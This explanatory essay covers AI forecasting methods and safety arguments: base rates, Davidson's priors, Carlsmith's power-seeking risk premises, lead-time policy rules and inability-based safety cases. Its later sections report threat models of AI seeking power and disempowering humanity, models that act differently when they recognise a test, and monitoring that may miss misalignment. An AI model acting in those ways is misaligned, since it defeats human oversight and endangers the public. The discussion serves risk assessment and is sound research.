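The calculation treats 1860 and 2026 as equal trials, although far more work can go into one year than another. Alpöge's proof alone probably contains more Lean code than people had ever written, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. If we count effort instead of years, Sevilla and Erdil's formula gives very different answers:

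| Growth of yearly effort | Next year's effort as a share of all past effort | Chance of success next year |
|---|---|---|
| None, after 166 years | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 4% a year | About 4% | 4% |
| 10% a year | About 10% | 9% |
| Doubling every year | About 100% | 50% |

When effort doubles every year, the coming year contains as much work as all previous years combined. Nobody measured the effort that went into the Riemann hypothesis, so none of these is the correct figure for 2026. It's also easy to choose a favourable measure once the proof exists. More effort doesn't always help, since a thousand copies of a model may repeat the same failed idea. But anyone who relies on a long history of failure should check whether most of the effort came early or late.

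### Davidson's semi-informative priors

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, developed a way to count effort. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and each year learned only how much effort was going into AI and that nobody had yet built artificial general intelligence (AGI). By AGI he meant software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. A prior is a probability held before considering the specific evidence. Davidson called his semi-informative because they draw on past technologies but ignore how good current AI is.

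His formula generalises Laplace's:

**P(success on the next trial) = 1 / (*N* + *n*/*v*)**

Here 1/*N* is the chance of success on the first trial and *n* is the number of failures so far. A smaller *v* makes each failure lower the estimate more. Setting *N* = 2 and *v* = 1 gives Laplace's rule.

A user has to choose four inputs. Davidson usually started the count in 1956, when the field of AI began, but also tried 2000, roughly when a very large project could first afford a computer as powerful as a human brain. He preferred a *v* between 0.5 and 1. A trial could be a year, a 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers, or a 1% increase in the computing power used to train the largest AI system.

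The chance on the first trial matters most and is the hardest to choose. Davidson looked at four reference classes. Mathematical conjectures suggested 1/170 a year. Technologies that transform work and society are rare, which suggested less than 1/130. Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build suggested 1/300 to 1/50, with an absolute minimum of 1/3,000. The last class, all technologies now in development, suggested less than 1/100, because a higher chance would predict an absurd number of breakthroughs. He considered all these arguments fairly weak and settled on 1/300, within a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100.

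With *N* = 300, *v* = 1 and 64 failed years by the end of 2020, the chance of AGI in the following 16 years is 16/379, or about 4%. Counting researchers instead of years roughly doubles that chance. Davidson assumed that AI research was growing by 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research in general, so each year of AI research counts as about 2.5 ordinary years. The 64 failed years then count as 159 and the next 16 as 40, so the chance is 40/(300 + 159 + 40), or 8%.

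| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, starting in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Davidson combined these versions and gave 10% of the initial weight to the possibility that AGI is impossible. Overall, he estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a low estimate of 1% and a high estimate of 18%.

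The calculation undermines the common argument that AGI must be far off because people have tried for so long. Someone who starts with 1/1,000 a year ends up at 1/1,064 after 64 failures, so the low number comes almost entirely from the starting assumption. The same method gives fusion a lower chance than Laplace's rule does. Davidson listed 11 ambitious scientific and technological advances, which took a median of 75 years. If we choose *N* so that fusion began with a 50% chance of success within 75 years, its chance for the next ten years is about 6%, compared with 12% under Laplace's rule. Even 6% may be too high, because his list contains only successes.

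The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, who reviewed the report, thought its inputs were too vague to support a precise final figure. The economist Robin Hanson objected in *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) that the model leaves out too many important details. He trusted it more for the date by which AGI has an even chance of arriving than for the small near-term probabilities that are its main results.

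Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist, called it the most serious attempt he had seen but wouldn't have bet on its conclusions. He mainly objected to reducing uncertainty to one number. If four of five equally plausible models put the chance that AGI is near at 0% and the fifth puts it at 100%, the average is 20%, the same as if all five put it at 20%. Halpern wanted decision-makers to keep the separate models and their weights, so they could guard against the one that would leave them worst off if ignored.

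Davidson's method also leaves out progress in AI, a weakness that has become more obvious since 2021. He calculated that if nobody had built AGI by the end of 2025, his central estimate for 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%. AI reached the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad during those years, but the update is based only on AGI not having arrived. Davidson acknowledged that his method excludes what many people consider the best evidence, which is how close AI is to AGI and how quickly it is improving.

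### Which past cases are like AI?

Any base rate also depends on the reference class. In January 2025 Amodei forecast that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by the end of 2027, a wait of about three years. Multiplying that wait by the slip factors from different fields gives these dates:

| If AI is like | Slip factors | Amodei's date becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Other recent AI software | 1 to 3 | End of 2027 to end of 2033 |
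| Self-driving cars | 1.6 to at least 7.6 | Late 2029 to 2047 or later |
| Fusion | 1.3 to 6.4 | Late 2028 to late 2043 |

The ranges overlap so much that the choice of field has a limited effect on the estimated slip factor. The median so far is just under 2 for both fusion and driving. The choice matters more when estimating whether a capability will exist by a given date. The probability is 80% if the forecast is classed with computing and 45% if it is classed with other fields. If the capability, once it existed, had a 5% chance of causing serious harm, the overall risk would be 4% in the first case and about 2% in the second.

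It helps to classify each capability separately rather than AI as a whole. Finding a proof resembles other software, because a program can check the result and anyone can copy it. Work that needs new factories or laboratories is more like fusion, since each attempt can take years to build. An AI that must work unsupervised without even rare serious mistakes is more like a self-driving car. The same model can belong to different classes depending on its use. A hacker may need an attack to work only once, so a capability too unreliable for a taxi service could already be dangerous.

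Forecasters often call reasoning from similar cases the "outside view", as opposed to reasoning from the details of the case. Kokotajlo once recommended using it much more, but later argued in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"* that people should stop using the term. He had heard the term applied to extending a trend, deferring to a crowd, correcting for a suspected bias, and rejecting an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He estimated that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class, while the rest gained credibility from a tested method they did not use.

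Kokotajlo had no objection to reference classes, and he cited Davidson's four as a proper use. But he wanted people to name their method, and to call a comparison with a few loosely similar cases an analogy. By that standard, "AI is like fusion" is an analogy, and so is most of what we can draw from the four histories. He also gave the example of someone who doubles a forecast because things usually take longer than people expect, but who admits they should look for data. The 17 promises provide some data for that habit, though only for promises by builders. Doubling the researchers' 27-year forecast for a Millennium problem would have made it less accurate.

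### Combining a base rate with an argument

Suppose a detailed argument implies a 90% chance that a new kind of battery will be on sale by 2035, while the base rate for dated forecasts outside computing is 45%. One way to combine the two probabilities is to average their log-odds, which are the natural logarithms of their odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.

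1. The argument's 90% is odds of 0.90/0.10 = 9, with a logarithm of 2.20.
2. The base rate's 45% is odds of 0.45/0.55 = 0.82, with a logarithm of −0.20.
3. With equal weights, the average is 1.00.
4. Reversing the logarithm gives odds of about 2.7, and 2.7/3.7 = 73%.

An ordinary average would give 67.5%. On a log-odds scale, the step from 99% to 99.9% is large because it makes failure ten times rarer. This is sensible when the person who says 99.9% has good reason to, but it also gives unjustified confidence a lot of influence.

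For example, suppose a developer argues that no known method would give AI a certain dangerous ability, and puts the chance of its arrival within 20 years at 0.1%. The base rate of failure for such claims is 20%. Averaging the log-odds gives 1.6%, and an ordinary average gives 10%. Under the 2% limit on arrival from the earlier safety-case example, the developer's argument would pass with the first method and fail with the second. A sensible precaution is to replace extreme probabilities with ones that the arguer's record supports. If one in 50 of the developer's similar claims had failed, 2% would replace 0.1%, and averaging the log-odds would give 6.7%.

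Averaging can also count the same confidence twice. Kahn and Wiener were at least 83% sure of each of their innovations, but only about 45% came true. If a similar forecast rests only on the forecaster's confidence, we should therefore give it a probability of 45%, not the 73% that averaging gives. The argument for the forecast should count in the average only if it contains evidence that forecasters like Kahn and Wiener lacked.

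The equal weights in the battery example are arbitrary too. Giving the argument a quarter of the weight produces 60%, and giving it three quarters produces 83%. Kokotajlo criticised forecasters for mixing methods with weights chosen by intuition, and said the research on good forecasting did not recommend this. If forecasters choose the weights before calculating the answer and publish both original estimates, other people can at least see how much the answer depends on the weights.

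### When specific evidence should outweigh the base rate

Instead of choosing a weight, we can ask how strongly a piece of evidence favours the claim:

**Odds after the evidence = odds before × (how likely the evidence is if the claim is true ÷ how likely it is if the claim is false)**

In October 2026, a forecaster who started from Laplace's 0.6% for the Riemann hypothesis would have put the odds of a proof within a year at 1 to 167. But AI had just solved the Navier–Stokes problem and more than a hundred others. If such results were 20 times more likely when a proof was coming that year than when it wasn't, the odds rose to 20 to 167, a probability of about 11%. To reach even odds, the results would have had to be 167 times more likely. The factor of 20 is only an illustration, but to choose one, a forecaster has to say how surprising the results would be if no proof were coming.

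Evidence should count for less if forecasters who turned out to be wrong had the same kind. Dostert had a working demonstration, the National Ignition Facility had computer simulations, and several carmakers had prototypes on the road. A demonstration or a simulation should therefore change a forecast's estimated probability only a little. Commonwealth Fusion's magnet tests deserve more weight because they addressed the main doubt physicists had raised about SPARC.

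Davidson gave other cases in which his method would be a poor guide. Once Apple has announced the release date of the next iPhone, forecasters don't need a prior for it. The number of transistors on a chip rose steadily enough for forecasters to extend the trend directly. A large settlement on Mars would have obvious forerunners, so their absence is good evidence that no such settlement will exist next year.

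A well-tested law of nature should outweigh a base rate drawn from almost any number of years. Sevilla and Erdil's formula, applied to the 251 years since the French Academy stopped examining perpetual motion machines, gives a 7% chance that someone will build one in the next 20 years. Conservation of energy is much stronger evidence that no one will. Most doubts about AI don't rest on such a law, and direct tests of current models are usually the best specific evidence available. Once a model reliably does a task under the conditions that matter, the capability has arrived, so the base rate is irrelevant.

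## When does "if AI becomes able to do this" justify acting now?

A base rate gives the chance that a capability will arrive, but many arguments about new technology leave that chance out. They go straight from what might become possible to what people must do about it. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticised this way of arguing in a 2007 paper on the ethics of nanotechnology. One of his examples was a conditional argument about intelligent machines.

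### How an "if" becomes a "then"

*If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007) describes statements that open with a possible technology and end with a consequence "that demands immediate attention". The speaker introduces the technology as only a possibility, but treats it as certain by the second half of the statement. Nordmann called this "foreshortening the conditional".

It is reasonable to say that if doctors ever had a treatment that stops ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding it amounts to murder. In the foreshortened version, anyone who doubts that research can produce the treatment is already complicit in murder. Nordmann didn't quote anyone who went quite that far. The closest was the life-extension advocate Aubrey de Grey, who saw no difference between saving a life with medicine and saving it by defeating ageing.

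Nordmann's example about machines came from futurologists, who argued that if machines become more intelligent and autonomous, lawmakers need to change criminal law to hold the machines responsible. He also criticised the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had written in 2006 that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI rested on a big assumption, so people should consider the alternative. Nordmann objected that being unable to rule something out is no reason to take it seriously. He was right that it doesn't establish how likely the thing is. But Bostrom concluded only that the possibility deserved thought, which looks sensible twenty years later.

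The first of Nordmann's three charges was that people who argue this way are credulous and accept weak evidence that the technology is coming. According to the draft minutes of one workshop, paralysed patients could spell out words through a brain–computer link at 40 bits a minute, up from 2 in 2002, and the link might match natural speech by 2020. Nordmann replied that no existing trend led from spelling by concentration to anything like speech. Both sides turned out to be partly wrong. In 2023 two teams in California turned attempted speech into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, at most about half the speed of conversation. They decoded the signals that the brain sends to the muscles used in speaking, rather than reading thoughts.

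Nordmann attributes part of this credulity to confusing two kinds of possibility. Something is physically possible if no law of nature forbids it, and technically possible if people can build it. Nanotechnology enthusiasts often assumed that whatever was physically possible was technically possible too. Simon Newcomb had made the opposite mistake about aeroplanes when he treated the limits of the designs he knew as limits on what anyone could build. What is technically possible changes with time, so a claim about it should include a date.

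Nordmann also argued that worrying about incredible futures is wasteful, because ethical concern is scarce and people who devote it to those futures have less left for current problems. While philosophers debated machines that read minds, few of them were discussing deep-brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes relieve tremors or depression and can also change a patient's mood. In *Mind the gap revisited*, Nordmann and Rip (2009) used this point to answer the editors of a book on nanoethics, who had suggested that raising irrelevant concerns does less harm than being unprepared. That comparison leaves out the other questions the same people could have worked on.

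Finally, he argued that some of the questions are unintelligible. He said we can't imagine ourselves as something other than we are, so we have no standpoint from which to judge a redesigned human species. He doubted that anyone could say whether humanity would be better off with more people like Gandhi or Martin Luther King.

Nordmann contrasted all this with global warming. People first established that the warming trend was real, without assuming any new inventions or scientific breakthroughs, and then looked for ways to slow it. He wrote that nobody was calling for an ethics of life under water. Forecasts about AI are less secure than climate forecasts, because a rising test score doesn't show what a system will be able to do outside the test. But the climate example also counts against waiting for certainty. Dutch engineers plan flood defences for sea levels that may not come for decades,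 because the defences take decades to build.

### Which charges survive

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008. As King, Whitaker and Jones reconstruct her argument in *Speculative Ethics*, some speculative possibilities would be very harmful or very good, and people can avoid the harmful ones and pursue the good ones only if they work out which is which. Ethicists should therefore consider future possibilities, including unlikely ones. Her example was rescuers who try to save a child trapped in a cave even when they will probably fail.

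King and colleagues replied that there are infinitely many possibilities, so Roache's argument doesn't help anyone choose which to consider. They added more caves to her example and argued that if several children are trapped and there are too few rescuers, the rescuers should start where they have the best chance. They settled on a middle position, that people should weigh speculative possibilities against current problems by how likely and how serious each one is.

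They also describe a case in which early work was useful even though the forecast behind it was wrong about the date. In 1999 Francis Collins, who led the Human Genome Project, imagined doctors in 2010 prescribing drugs to suit each patient's genes. That hadn't happened by 2010, but the project had set aside 5% of its budget for ethical, legal and social questions, and this work helped others write guidelines and laws on genetic information. Nanotechnology was the opposite case. Eric Drexler's 1986 scenario of self-copying machines that turn the world into "grey goo" drew attention for years, and Drexler later acknowledged that manufacturing at that scale didn't need self-copying machines.

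Armin Grunwald, a philosopher who studies technology assessment, took Nordmann's criticism as a reason to change the method. He argued that ethics always depends on assumptions about the future, so ethicists should first examine how well founded those assumptions are. He proposed calling early thinking about remote technologies "explorative philosophy", so that nobody mistakes it for advice on an actual decision. *Responsibility through Anticipation?* (Urueña, 2022) adds that Nordmann understood anticipation narrowly, as knowledge of what will come, and that people can also use imagined futures to question present plans and promises.

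The charge of credulity still supports one rule, which is that an argument that starts with "if AI becomes able to do this" must not later assume that it will. The charge doesn't show that the capability is unlikely, and it is much weaker for AI now than it was in 2007. Nordmann himself accepted that extrapolation is reasonable when it guides research that someone is currently funding. AI that does AI research now meets that test, since companies are openly spending money to build it.

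Nordmann's charge that such concern is wasted still partly holds. Whether it is wasted depends on how likely the capability is and how long people need to prepare, and Nordmann estimated neither. The charge of unintelligibility applies mostly to redesigning people. We can understand why we wouldn't want an AI to shut down a hospital or take control of a government without imagining a new kind of human.

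### Carlsmith's six premises

A conditional argument can avoid foreshortening by giving the "if" a probability. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) does this for one of the main arguments that AI is dangerous. According to that argument, AI systems could gain and keep power over people because power helps them reach goals that nobody meant them to have. This could cause an existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He splits the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and estimates the probability of each one given that all the earlier ones are true.

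| Premise | Probability | Overall risk if this premise were certain |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build, at an affordable cost, AI that plans, understands power, and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 7.9% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 6.4% |
| 3. It is much harder to build such AI without unintended power-seeking than to build a power-seeking version that still looks attractive to use | 40% | 12.8% |
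| 4. Some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 7.9% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 12.8% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% |

The overall risk is the product:

**0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%**

Only the first premise is a capability assumption. Someone who was sure of it would replace 65% with 100%, which would raise the result to just 7.9%. This matters at the end of 2026 because much of the premise has arguably come true. AI has proved theorems that the best mathematicians had tried and failed to prove, and it works as an agent. OpenAI also rates its newest models Critical for cybersecurity, and hacking is one of the abilities Carlsmith listed.

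A sceptic therefore can't lower the total much by doubting capability alone. To bring it below 1% while accepting Carlsmith's other figures, the sceptic would have to put the first premise below 13%. The third and fifth premises matter more, because Carlsmith was least sure of them. He thought developers might find it fairly easy to train power-seeking out of their systems, at least well enough for the situations the systems would actually meet. He also thought people would probably respond to early failures. A trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, would still be far less serious than the end of human control. But he expected competition to push careless developers into using systems they didn't fully trust, and others into following them.

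In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Setting the probability of the first premise to 100% gives only 7.9%, so faster progress in AI can't explain the change unless it also affected his other figures. It may well have, because if such systems arrive in 2030 rather than 2060, the later premises have thirty more years to come true before 2070.

Nordmann's charge of unintelligibility has some force against the sixth premise. Whether a future without human control would be a catastrophe depends on what the AI systems would do, and Carlsmith said he hadn't thought about this premise very much. But doubts about it have to be large to matter, since lowering its probability from 95% to 50% would still leave a risk of 2.7%.

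### What can go wrong when people multiply

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to become the Republican presidential candidate. He gave Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each, which implies less than 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied at most a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave Trump 75%. Trump won the nomination. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy, and *Multiple Stage Fallacy* quotes him calling the multiplication of stages "a doomed methodology".

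Multiplying the probabilities is correct as long as each one assumes the earlier stages have already happened, which people find hard to do. If Trump had already won four stages, Silver would have been wrong about his appeal, so Trump's chance of winning the fifth should be much higher than it looked in advance.

Carlsmith's two 40% premises show how large the error from treating premises as independent can be. Suppose controlling advanced AI is equally likely to be hard or easy, and each premise has a 70% chance of being true if it's hard and a 10% chance if it's easy. Each premise then has a 40% chance on average, and multiplying the averages gives 16%. But the chance that both are true is half of 0.7 × 0.7 plus half of 0.1 × 0.1, which is 25%. So if the first is true, the chance of the second rises from 40% to 62.5%. Carlsmith tried to make this kind of adjustment. If he hadn't, correcting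 the second of the two, his fifth premise, in this way would raise his total from 5.1% to 8.0%, slightly more than certainty about the capability would.

Adding stages can also lower the estimate without any new evidence. People are reluctant to give a stage more than 80% or 90%, and ten stages at 80% multiply to 11%. As a check, Carlsmith restated his argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He didn't think this proved much, since he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. Using fewer premises can also mislead, because it can hide how many separate things have to happen.

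A chain also leaves out other routes to the same result. Trump won enough delegates in Silver's fifth stage that he didn't need the sixth. A developer might build dangerous AI out of curiosity, without strong incentives, or release it by accident. One reader of Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* complained that he had treated the product of the six premises as the whole risk from power-seeking AI. The final report describes the product as a lower bound and suggests adding a percentage point or two.

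These errors all make the product too low. Bates argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that a single figure can also make the danger look greater than it probably is. He estimates the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at 1.6%, and stresses that an average is misleading when the inputs are very uncertain. Joseph Halpern made a similar objection to Davidson's estimate. If nine of ten equally plausible models give a risk of 0.1% and the tenth gives 20%, the average is 2.1%, about twenty times what most of the models give. But someone deciding whether to take a precaution should use the average, because the tenth model may be right. The spread is also a good reason to fund research that could show which model is right.

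The whole argument might be mistaken as well. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk holds only if the calculation is sound. The full probability is

**P(harm) = P(harm | argument sound) × P(argument sound) + P(harm | argument flawed) × P(argument flawed)**

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report has a one in a thousand chance of being seriously flawed, and the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand if it is, the overall risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. One in a thousand is a low estimate of the flaw rate. Ord and his colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received the scrutiny that the top journals get, and many flawed papers would still escape retraction.

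This correction changes Carlsmith's result only moderately. If his argument has a 30% chance of being badly wrong, and the risk is 1% in that case, the total falls from 5.1% to 3.9%. The correction changes the results of very reassuring arguments far more. If a safety case puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.001%, but has a 5% chance of being flawed, and the risk is 2% if it is, the total is 0.1%, a hundred times higher. As Ord and colleagues note, the correction lowers the estimate when an argument claims that disaster is nearly certain.

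### Whether governments should use such numbers

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) rejects the use of these estimates in public policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from the records of similar drivers, but no past events resemble human extinction by AI. Astronomers can calculate the risk from asteroids because they understand the physics and have observed thousands of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and its regulation will develop. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgement, and their estimates differ widely. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by AI before 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero.

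A good record on other questions doesn't settle which forecaster to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. She would put a one-in-a-million risk at 1%, which is ten thousand times too high. Yet it would take around a trillion forecasts to tell from Brier scores, with 95% confidence, which of the two is better.

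Their other objection, a political one, is that governments have to justify restrictions to the people they harm, such as companies that depend on freely available AI models, and can't do so with a guess. They don't object to private organisations using such estimates.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends rough probabilities with the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in 1986. Engineers had warned against the launch, though they had no large trials to draw on. Decision-makers often have to use contested expert estimates, because doing nothing is also a choice. A government that declines to regulate AI is acting as though the risk is small enough to accept, even if it never states a number.

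Narayanan and Kapoor are right that "5%" has no authority on its own. But their strongest points concern extinction, the last step of the argument, and the earlier steps are easier to investigate. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) turns Carlsmith's premises into separate claims that researchers can investigate, such as whether an AI system knows if it is still in training. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates, and to find them we have to know at what probability a decision changes.

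### The lead-time rule

Suppose a government can start preparing a safety measure now or review the question later. If the capability arrives so late that a measure started at the review would already be working, the government loses nothing by waiting. The chance that AI will ever gain the capability is therefore the wrong number to argue about. What matters is the chance that the capability will arrive before a later start could be ready, which covers the time until the review plus the lead time of the measure. The government should act now if

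**p × B > (1 − p) × C**

Here *p* is that chance, *B* is the expected loss that an early start avoids if the capability arrives in time to matter, and *C* is what the government wastes if the capability doesn't arrive in time. This is the same as acting when *p* is greater than *C* / (*B* + *C*).

For example, imagine a government that fears AI will become able to shut down its power grid. New control equipment takes four years to install, and the next review is in two years. If the government waits for the review, the equipment won't be ready for six years, so ordering now gains two years of protection. Assume the following:

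- The equipment costs $300 million, all of it wasted if AI can't attack the grid within six years.
- If AI can, there is a 5% chance of a successful attack in the two years that an early order would cover.
- An attack would cost $60 billion, and the equipment would prevent 90% of the damage.

The loss avoided is 0.05 × $60 billion × 0.9 = $2.7 billion. The government should order now if the chance of arrival within six years is above 0.3 / (2.7 + 0.3), or 10%, and wait if it is below that. At a 20% chance, ordering now saves an expected $540 million and wastes an expected $240 million, while at 5% it saves $135 million and wastes $285 million. Two advisers who put the chance at 15% and 60% should both recommend ordering now, even though they disagree strongly about AI.

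Lead time can change the decision even when everyone agrees about AI. The next table keeps the 10% threshold and the review in two years, and shows the chance that the capability arrives too soon for a later start:

| Chance of arrival each year | Measure takes six months | Measure takes four years | Measure takes ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2%, wait | 6%, wait | 11%, act |
| 2% | 5%, wait | 11%, act | 22%, act |
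| 3% | 7%, wait | 17%, act | 31%, act |
| 5% | 12%, act | 26%, act | 46%, act |

We can estimate the yearly chance from a base rate. For things that no known method can do, the estimate is a 20% chance within 20 years, or about 1% a year. That would justify an early start only on the ten-year measure.

The futurologists' argument about criminal law also fails under this rule, even though its "if" has largely come true now that AI agents act on their own in many jobs. A parliament can change its criminal law within a few years, and in 2007 such agents were much further away than that, so lawmakers were right to wait.

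Cheap measures pass the test under a very wide range of estimates. If the government could get the same protection for $3 million, the threshold would fall to 0.1%, and most people on both sides of the AI debate could support the measure. Spending can also shorten the lead time. If designing the equipment in advance cut installation from four years to two, then with a 2% chance of arrival each year, the relevant chance would drop from 11% to 8%, and the government could safely wait until the review to place the main order.

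Expensive measures need much stronger evidence. If the only way to protect the grid were a ban on advanced AI that cost the country $30 billion, the threshold would be 92%. A restriction can also do harm by delaying useful products or concentrating power in the few companies it exempts. Urueña discusses the Collingridge dilemma, which makes these decisions harder: people can most easily change a technology's course early, when they know least about its consequences. Waiting for better evidence may therefore make acting harder, and the government should include that in *B*.

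If the possible loss is large enough, the rule seems to require action however small its probability. Roache cited a lawsuit to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, in case it made a black hole that destroyed the Earth. King and his colleagues replied that a ban on everything with some chance of causing a catastrophe would also ban ordinary chemistry, since nobody can rule out a chain reaction that destroys the ozone layer. *Big Bang, Low Bar* answers that the claimed probabilities for AI are far from tiny. That is true of Carlsmith's 5%, but it doesn't help with arguments that rest only on "we can't rule it out". In those cases, we can just as easily imagine a tiny chance that the precaution itself leads to disaster, so the rule gives no clear answer.

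Waiting also works only if someone notices the capability coming. A developer can promise to act once a test reveals an ability, but the promise helps only if the test gives enough warning to put the safety measure in place. Forecasts may not give enough warning either. Just before AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, forecasters on Metaculus expected a proof in about 2035.

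## How long can safety rest on what an AI cannot do?

A developer that promises to act once a dangerous ability appears is relying, until then, on the model not having it. This is an inability argument. It is the easiest kind of safety argument to check, because testers can watch a model fail, but it stops holding as models improve, so anyone who uses one needs to estimate when that will happen.

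### Building the argument

Suppose a developer wants to show that its model can't shut down a power grid. The argument has four steps:

1. **Name the harm.** The model, without human help, cuts off power to a million people for a day.
2. **Find the tasks it requires.** The model would have to discover an unknown flaw in the grid's software, get in unnoticed and keep its access for weeks.
3. **Test the model on safe versions of those tasks,** such as a copy of the network that controls nothing.
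4. **Add a margin.** Users may later find better prompts or give the model better tools, so it should fail even when testers give it more help than they expect anyone else to.

To show that a model can't carry out a harmful plan, the developer needs to prove only that it can't do one of the steps. But that step has to be one that the model can't get around and that a human accomplice couldn't do for it.

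A few failed attempts are also weak evidence that a model can't do a task. METR normally gives a model six attempts at each task, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model that succeeds 39% of the time will fail all six about 5% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 1%, testers need 299 failures in a row. Even a 1% success rate may be too high, since someone who can try 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

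### What has to be true besides the test results

The argument assumes that testing reveals everything a model can do. METR tries different sets of tools on a small group of tasks before the main test, and checks that the model had enough computing budget, but a user may still find a better method later. A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. METR (2026) raised this problem in March, when it doubted whether Anthropic's alignment tests of Claude Opus 4.6 were sensitive enough.

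A safety argument that rests on what an AI cannot do also assumes that easier abilities will appear first and serve as a warning. But AI abilities don't always appear in the order people expect. In November 2026, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge had found with Claude. In the same month, METR published the results of asking models to design new AI evaluations. Its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Anyone who expected AI to show good judgement in everyday research before it proved famous theorems would have had no warning of the proof.

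Finally, the gap between the warning and the danger has to be long enough for people to act. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, forecast that by the end of the year the best model would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. The best model measured by then had reached about five hours. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that a model released two and a half months after that one reached about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true increase may have been tiny or very large.

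If the three assumptions are independent and each has a 90% chance of being true, there is a 73% chance that all of them are true. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1% if any of them is false. The total risk is then 0.27 × 0.01 = 0.27%, nearly three times the 0.1% that *Safety Cases* suggested as acceptable. A safeguard that would stop nine out of ten of those catastrophes reduces the risk to 0.027%. A developer can therefore gain much more confidence by adding a second line of defence than by repeating the same tests.

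### What METR concluded in October

Anthropic's August 2026 report bases its safety argument only partly on what AI cannot do. It also argues that severe misalignment is unlikely and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. But Anthropic is less sure about safeguards in the worst case, where a model has harmful goals in most situations and nobody knows, and it calls catastrophic harm from this only "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

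Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined these arguments for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

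METR's review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR made small changes after hearing from the company but kept its conclusions.

It makes sense that evidence about capability carried the most weight. Testers learn something about what a model can do when it fails a difficult task despite a serious effort to help it, but when it behaves well, they don't know whether it would do the same outside a test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that training may simply have taught models to do well on the alignment benchmarks.

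METR (2025) had used similar reasoning a year earlier. It thought Claude Opus 4 could in theory be doing significant "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would miss, but considered this unlikely, partly because the model's capabilities were limited. The best publicly available models could then do software tasks of a little over two hours about half the time. By May 2026, the figure was at least 16 hours. If capabilities keep growing and the other evidence doesn't improve, METR's main reason for agreeing with Anthropic will disappear, even if nobody sees a model misbehave.

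### From "it can't" to "we can't rule it out"

Developers have already stopped relying on inability in some areas. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it could no longer clearly rule out, as it had for every earlier model, that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons, so it added stronger safeguards. In July 2025, OpenAI said in its system card for ChatGPT agent that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but would treat it as though it could. In August, Google reported in its model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think that the model had reached an early warning level for similar risks.

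None of the three companies said that its model could definitely provide this help, but they no longer had evidence that it couldn't. This is the right time to add safeguards, because waiting for proof of the danger could mean waiting until someone causes harm.

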